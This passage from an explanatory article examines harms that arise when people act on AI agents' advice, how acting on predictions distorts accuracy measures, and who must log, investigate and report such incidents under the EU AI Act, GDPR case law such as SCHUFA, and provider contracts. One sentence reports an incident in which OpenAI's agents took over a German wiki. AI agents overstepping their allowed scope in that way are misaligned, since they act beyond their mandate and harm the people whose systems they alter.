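The researchers call the assistance "safe" in the paper's abstract, and reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. But later in the paper, the researchers caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

### How acting on a warning changes the data

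Measuring an agent's accuracy is also difficult once people act on its advice. Suppose an agent warns engineers about 100 servers, 80 of which would fail without repairs. The engineers repair all 100, and only eight fail. Someone who checked the warnings against the failures would conclude that the agent was right 8% of the time, when the true figure was 80%. A model retrained on these records would learn that the warning signs are usually harmless, so it would give fewer warnings and more servers would fail. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which predictions alter the data that developers later use for retraining.

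Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, according to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), but the problem is much older. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who believed that authoritative economic forecasts would invalidate themselves by changing what people did. Later scholars showed that a forecaster could, in principle, find a prediction that would still be correct after people reacted to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that there is always an efficient way to make accurate performative predictions, but adds that they are often undesirable.

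An accurate prediction can do harm if it leads people to bring about the bad outcome it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding treatment from the patients it would have helped most.

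The model then appears to improve. In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 70% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survived for six months. Under the new policy, survival in the fast group falls to 25%. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.73, while overall survival falls from 55% to 47.5%, or 75 more deaths within six months for every 1,000 patients.

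A model's AUC can also fall because the model helped. If a hospital gives extra treatment to high-risk patients and it works, their outcomes will become more like everyone else's, which lowers the AUC. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it.

Calibration, another measure of accuracy, can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the change was for the better. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 25% of them now survive, so the model is no longer calibrated. It would also have lost calibration if a new treatment had saved more of these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it can't have improved treatment decisions. Either the decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for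 patients on whom the treatment had no effect. The proof covers a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic. They recommend randomising which clinicians can use a model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

Advice can also distort the record without changing the outcome. If an analyst closes a security alert because an agent called it a false alarm, the company's records will count it as a confirmed false alarm. If the alert was real, the agent will still appear to have been right until someone finds the intruder. The company can correct for this by investigating a random sample of alerts, whatever the agent advised. Suppose the agent dismisses 1,000 alerts a month and ten of them are real. A team that thoroughly investigated 100 of them at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one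 of the ten.

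## Who must look for these effects and report them

An organisation may not spend staff time investigating a random sample of alerts unless somebody has a duty to look. Assigning that duty is difficult because each party knows only part of what happened. The provider has records of the model and how it produced an answer. The deployer can find out which employee read the answer and which system that employee changed. The person who loses a loan or gets the wrong treatment knows the result, but may not know that an AI system contributed to it.

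The European Union's AI Act places most of the relevant duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that scores loan applicants, sorts CVs or marks exams, and safety components in transport networks or robot-assisted surgery. EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, and the earliest will now apply from December 2027.

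### Logs and monitoring for high-risk systems

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build automatic logging into the system | Changes that people make in other systems |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Harm that appears after the logs have gone |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and pass on risks and incidents | What staff did after reading an output |
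| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Anything deployers don't know or don't pass on |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Harm that nobody has connected with the system |

According to Agent Liability EU, a website on the Act's consequences for AI agents, the provider must build the logging and the deployer must use it and retain the results. These duties apply to logs that the AI system generates automatically. These articles don't cover the separate change history of a loan file or an access-control service.

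The Polish business site Infor.pl points out, in *AI popełniła poważny błąd* (roughly, "AI made a serious mistake"), that an employee's later decision may turn an AI system's wrong output into serious harm. The company may then have to establish what data the system received, what it produced, who saw the output, how they interpreted it and what they did next.

A deployer has to keep only the logs under its control, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 26*. A hospital whose system runs on the provider's computers may have no logs to keep. Deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could easily lose the record of a scan before anyone discovered that the system had missed a tumour.

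Providers strongly influence what deployers monitor because, according to INNOQ's online edition of the Act, Article 26 has deployers monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. A hospital could fully follow instructions that cover only response times and error messages and learn nothing about what people do with the advice, whereas it would learn something if the instructions included recording how often doctors accept, alter or reject a suggestion. Banks and other financial institutions can meet this monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law, so they may not set up separate monitoring.

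Deployers may also lack evidence that a person was in charge. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart to show that someone oversees their AI systems. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what that person can decide, what triggers an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. According to IAPP, many medium-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but cannot prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

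According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, the Act also requires deployers to inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, and to notify workers and their representatives when using a high-risk system in the workplace. An applicant who knows that a bank used an AI system can at least ask whether the system made a mistake.

### When harm through a person counts as an incident

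Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In September 2025, the Commission published a draft explaining how it would interpret this definition.

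Paragraph 13 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* covers human-mediated effects, although it doesn't use the term. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. In one example, an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical image leads a physician to make a wrong diagnosis, which harms the patient. The draft also counts a person's failure to act, as in its example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor who then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

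Paragraph 14 limits the definition to incidents in which the user either used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users.

The draft doesn't explain what happens if the physician accepted the wrong analysis without checking it. The better reading is that the incident still counts, because failing to check is foreseeable. Excluding these incidents would remove many of the cases paragraph 13 is meant to include, since the harm often happens when nobody checks. A provider could call the error unexpected, particularly if its instructions told physicians to examine every image themselves, but it can hardly claim this when the AI Act expects human overseers to stay alert to automation bias.

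Other mistakes would not be covered. If the system correctly identified a tumour but the physician entered the result in the wrong patient's file, the physician's error would be the cause. It is less clear whether the mistake would be covered if two patients' results looked almost identical on the screen. EU medical-device law explicitly includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" in its definition of an incident. The Commission mentions that definition in a footnote but has no equivalent wording for the AI Act.

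The same reasoning applies to engineers. Suppose a water company uses a high-risk agent to recommend valve settings, and an engineer applies a dangerous recommendation without checking it. The agent's error is then an indirect cause of the damage. If the agent had recommended a safe setting and the engineer had mistyped it, the damage would be due to user error. A general warning that the agent can make mistakes, like the disclaimer below the agent's post at Meta, should not be enough to make the engineer's trust "unexpected". If it were, a provider could avoid every such report by adding one sentence to its product.

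Even if the AI system caused the harm, the provider may not have to report it under the AI Act. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. Software that analyses medical images is usually a medical device, so the injury in the Commission's example would normally be a matter for medical-device regulators. A similar limit applies to critical infrastructure, including the invented water company, because other EU laws already require operators to report disruptions. The wrongly refused loan in the Commission's example might not be reportable either, because the Commission proposes to count only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. The examples in paragraph 13 are therefore a guide to causation, not to what a provider must report.

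Providers judge this first, and they have an interest in concluding that the user was at fault. The Act's wording gives them some room to do so. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident becomes serious, and asks how anyone could apply the threshold uniformly.

### Deadlines, and the postponed start

A provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest permitted times run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident:

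- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and add to it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It has to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. If a high-risk agent had relied on an outdated page, for example, someone should save a copy of the page before correcting it, so that investigators can ask the agent the same question under the original conditions.

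A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

These deadlines are strict, but they start only when someone connects the harm with the AI system. If a hospital blames a missed diagnosis on the doctor, it has no reason to contact the provider. The provider never learns of the incident, so the 15 days never begin, even though nobody has concealed anything. The hospital would have needed some record of the advice to know that it had something to report.

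The duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. It moved the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The duties cover systems in service before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though it is unclear how this applies to public authorities. A bank could therefore use an older credit-scoring system for years without being subject to these duties.

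The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of its guidance. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73* shows. The Commission missed it, issued the draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but that month Latvia's central bank still described the guidance as a draft in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The draft has blanks for examples the Commission intended to add, including one on medical devices, so the treatment of users' errors could still change.

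### The SCHUFA judgment

A court has considered whether a company that only gives advice can be responsible for the decision that follows. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and lenders use these scores when considering applications. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what information it held about her and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

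OQ complained to the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint, and then appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges reasoned as follows:

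1. The word "decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
3. The score significantly affected OQ, because the lender "draws strongly" on such scores. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.
4. Calculating the score therefore met all three conditions in Article 22 and was itself an automated decision.
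5. A narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

As a result, the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including a way to challenge the decision. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it.

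The judgment means that providers of AI agents can remain responsible even when a human takes the last step. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and a recruiter rejects nearly everyone in the bottom half. The ranking could count as a decision about those applicants, even though the recruiter sends the rejections. It probably wouldn't if the recruiter read every application and often disagreed with the agent. A deployer that records whether staff accept, alter or reject the agent's advice would have useful evidence of which case applies.

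In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone and merely information when another weighs it against other factors. But the scoring company has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests that regulators could treat every credit score as a decision, and points to a US law that requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how anyone uses them. An agent's provider would find it even harder to predict how people will use the agent's answers, since they may cover everything from holiday policy to dismissals.

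The comparison with SCHUFA doesn't extend to most advice. Article 22 protects people when someone uses their personal data to make a decision about them. In the invented dashboard example, the agent didn't assess the contractors or make a decision about the employees whose salaries the contractors could then read. It also gave only one piece of advice, whereas the judges relied on evidence that lenders regularly followed SCHUFA's scores. The judgment gives people rights to information and to challenge a decision, but it doesn't require a provider to find out what happened after giving advice.

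The same court later strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling helps people who know that a score counted against them, but not those who never learn that someone followed an agent's advice.

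### Advice that these rules leave out

Most internal engineering advice is not high-risk under the AI Act. An agent that explains how to give someone access to a dashboard, or a tool that summarises a company's wiki, doesn't fit any of the Commission's examples. The incidents at Meta and Amazon therefore probably would not have led to a report under Article 73, even if the duties had already applied. A shopping site's outage would also fail the Commission's test for irreversibility if engineers could restore the service in a few hours.

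Other laws may still require a report of the harm. If Dana Whitlock's company is subject to the GDPR, the exposure of its payroll could be a personal data breach, which it would normally have to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. The EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires organisations in important sectors to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Financial firms must report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

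These duties depend on the harm, whether or not AI was involved. They are more useful than the AI Act for finding human-mediated effects because the company must investigate even if it doesn't suspect the agent. However, if the company reports only what changed and who changed it, the authority will learn about the exposed salaries but not the outdated help page.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the Act's definition of a serious incident, and neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said which provision required the report. The agents had written on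 the wiki themselves, so the evidence was public. OpenAI would find it much harder to discover that an engineer at another company had followed a wrong answer.

Hennis points out that the Code of Practice for these models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, requires signatories to take account of "near misses", a term that doesn't appear in the AI Act. Taking account of near misses would be useful more widely. If the payroll owner had rejected Whitlock's change, nobody would have been harmed and there would have been nothing to report under Article 73, but the company could still have warned the provider that its agent was relying on old pages. The Code also recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to report unclear cases.

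US lawmakers have also focused on what agents do themselves. On 1 October 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The US law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that the bill could make companies that build and run agents liable when those agents hack into other systems. On that description, it would not cover an engineer who causes an outage by following an agent's advice.

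### Who managers think should answer

If the law doesn't assign responsibility, a company has to do so itself, and managers disagree about how. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a 2026 Wharton School survey that asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for a serious AI mistake. About a quarter each chose the employee using the tool, that employee's manager and the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure.

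The survey measured opinions about blame, which are a poor guide to who can find a mistake. An employee can report which answer they followed, but usually can't tell whether the agent gave the same answer to fifty colleagues. A risk team with access to the agent's log could find that out. Respondents' opinions may also depend on the kind of mistake they imagined. In the cases that Entrepreneur describes alongside the survey, the effects were direct, because AI systems themselves sent false messages to over 18,000 customers and published a wrong price. Respondents might have blamed the employee more often if the employee had read the agent's answer and then acted on it.

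Advice is common in these companies. In the same survey, 35% of managers said they used AI for suggestions or drafts and left the final decision to a person. Another 48% let AI do work that a person had to approve first, and only 17% let it run autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. These figures come from a Bloomberg report relayed by the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh in *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* ("When AI causes an incident, who is responsible?"). Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible for mistakes, they most often replied that they had never thought about it.

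*Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports on a Pearl Meyer survey in which only 34% of top executives and 53% of board members said it was consistently clear which executive or team made decisions about AI. At a company where this is unclear, an engineer's warning that an agent is giving dangerous advice may not reach anyone with the authority to switch the agent off.

Without a clear rule, people may blame the person who acted. Researchers cited in Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* found that people held a human more responsible for a mistake when the human had worked with an AI system rather than another person. Participants did this even when judging themselves.

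### What contracts put on the customer

Contracts between providers and business customers tend to make the customer responsible. Dickinson Wright quotes one major provider's updated terms, which make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The trade publication Reworked reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all refuse to guarantee accurate outputs, exclude liability for consequential losses and typically limit damages to the previous 12 months' fees. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, quotes several clauses, and the web hosting company Vercel (2026) has described changes to its own terms.

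| Company | Term | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supplies its services "as is" | Advice and actions |
| Microsoft | Users are responsible for how they use Copilot's outputs, which may not be suitable for decision-making | Advice |
| Anthropic | Users should not rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming that they are accurate | Advice and actions |
| Replit | Users are solely responsible for evaluating AI output, and Replit accepts no liability for reliance on it | Advice |
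| Vercel | The actions of third-party tools that a customer has authorised bind the customer | Actions |

The limit on damages can leave a customer bearing almost all of a loss. Suppose a company pays €30,000 a year for an agent, and an engineer who follows the agent's advice causes an outage that costs the company €3 million. The company could recover at most €30,000, or 1% of its loss. It might recover less, because lost sales may be excluded as consequential losses.

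Providers have a reasonable case for some of these terms. They can't see the customer's systems or control who acts on an answer, and they would have to charge far more if they paid for every outage. But a requirement to confirm every output independently is unrealistic if the provider sells the agent as a way to save time. It is also hardest to meet for people such as an engineer who consulted the agent because they didn't know the answer.

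A contract can decide which company bears a loss, but it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Dickinson Wright summarises, a customer had relied on wrong advice from the airline's chatbot. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answers. Responsibility can also extend to the provider. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that a company supplying AI hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's legal agent. The decision did not establish that the company had discriminated.

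These terms mostly settle who pays and leave open who has to look for bad advice. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask the provider to keep the agent's log for as long as the customer keeps its own change history, to hand over relevant entries within a few days of an incident, and to warn other customers who may have received the same wrong answer. In return, the customer could agree to report harmful advice, including near misses. Smaller companies usually have to accept standard terms, but they can keep their own copies of the answers their staff act on, at least for changes to sensitive systems, so an investigation doesn't depend on the provider's records.
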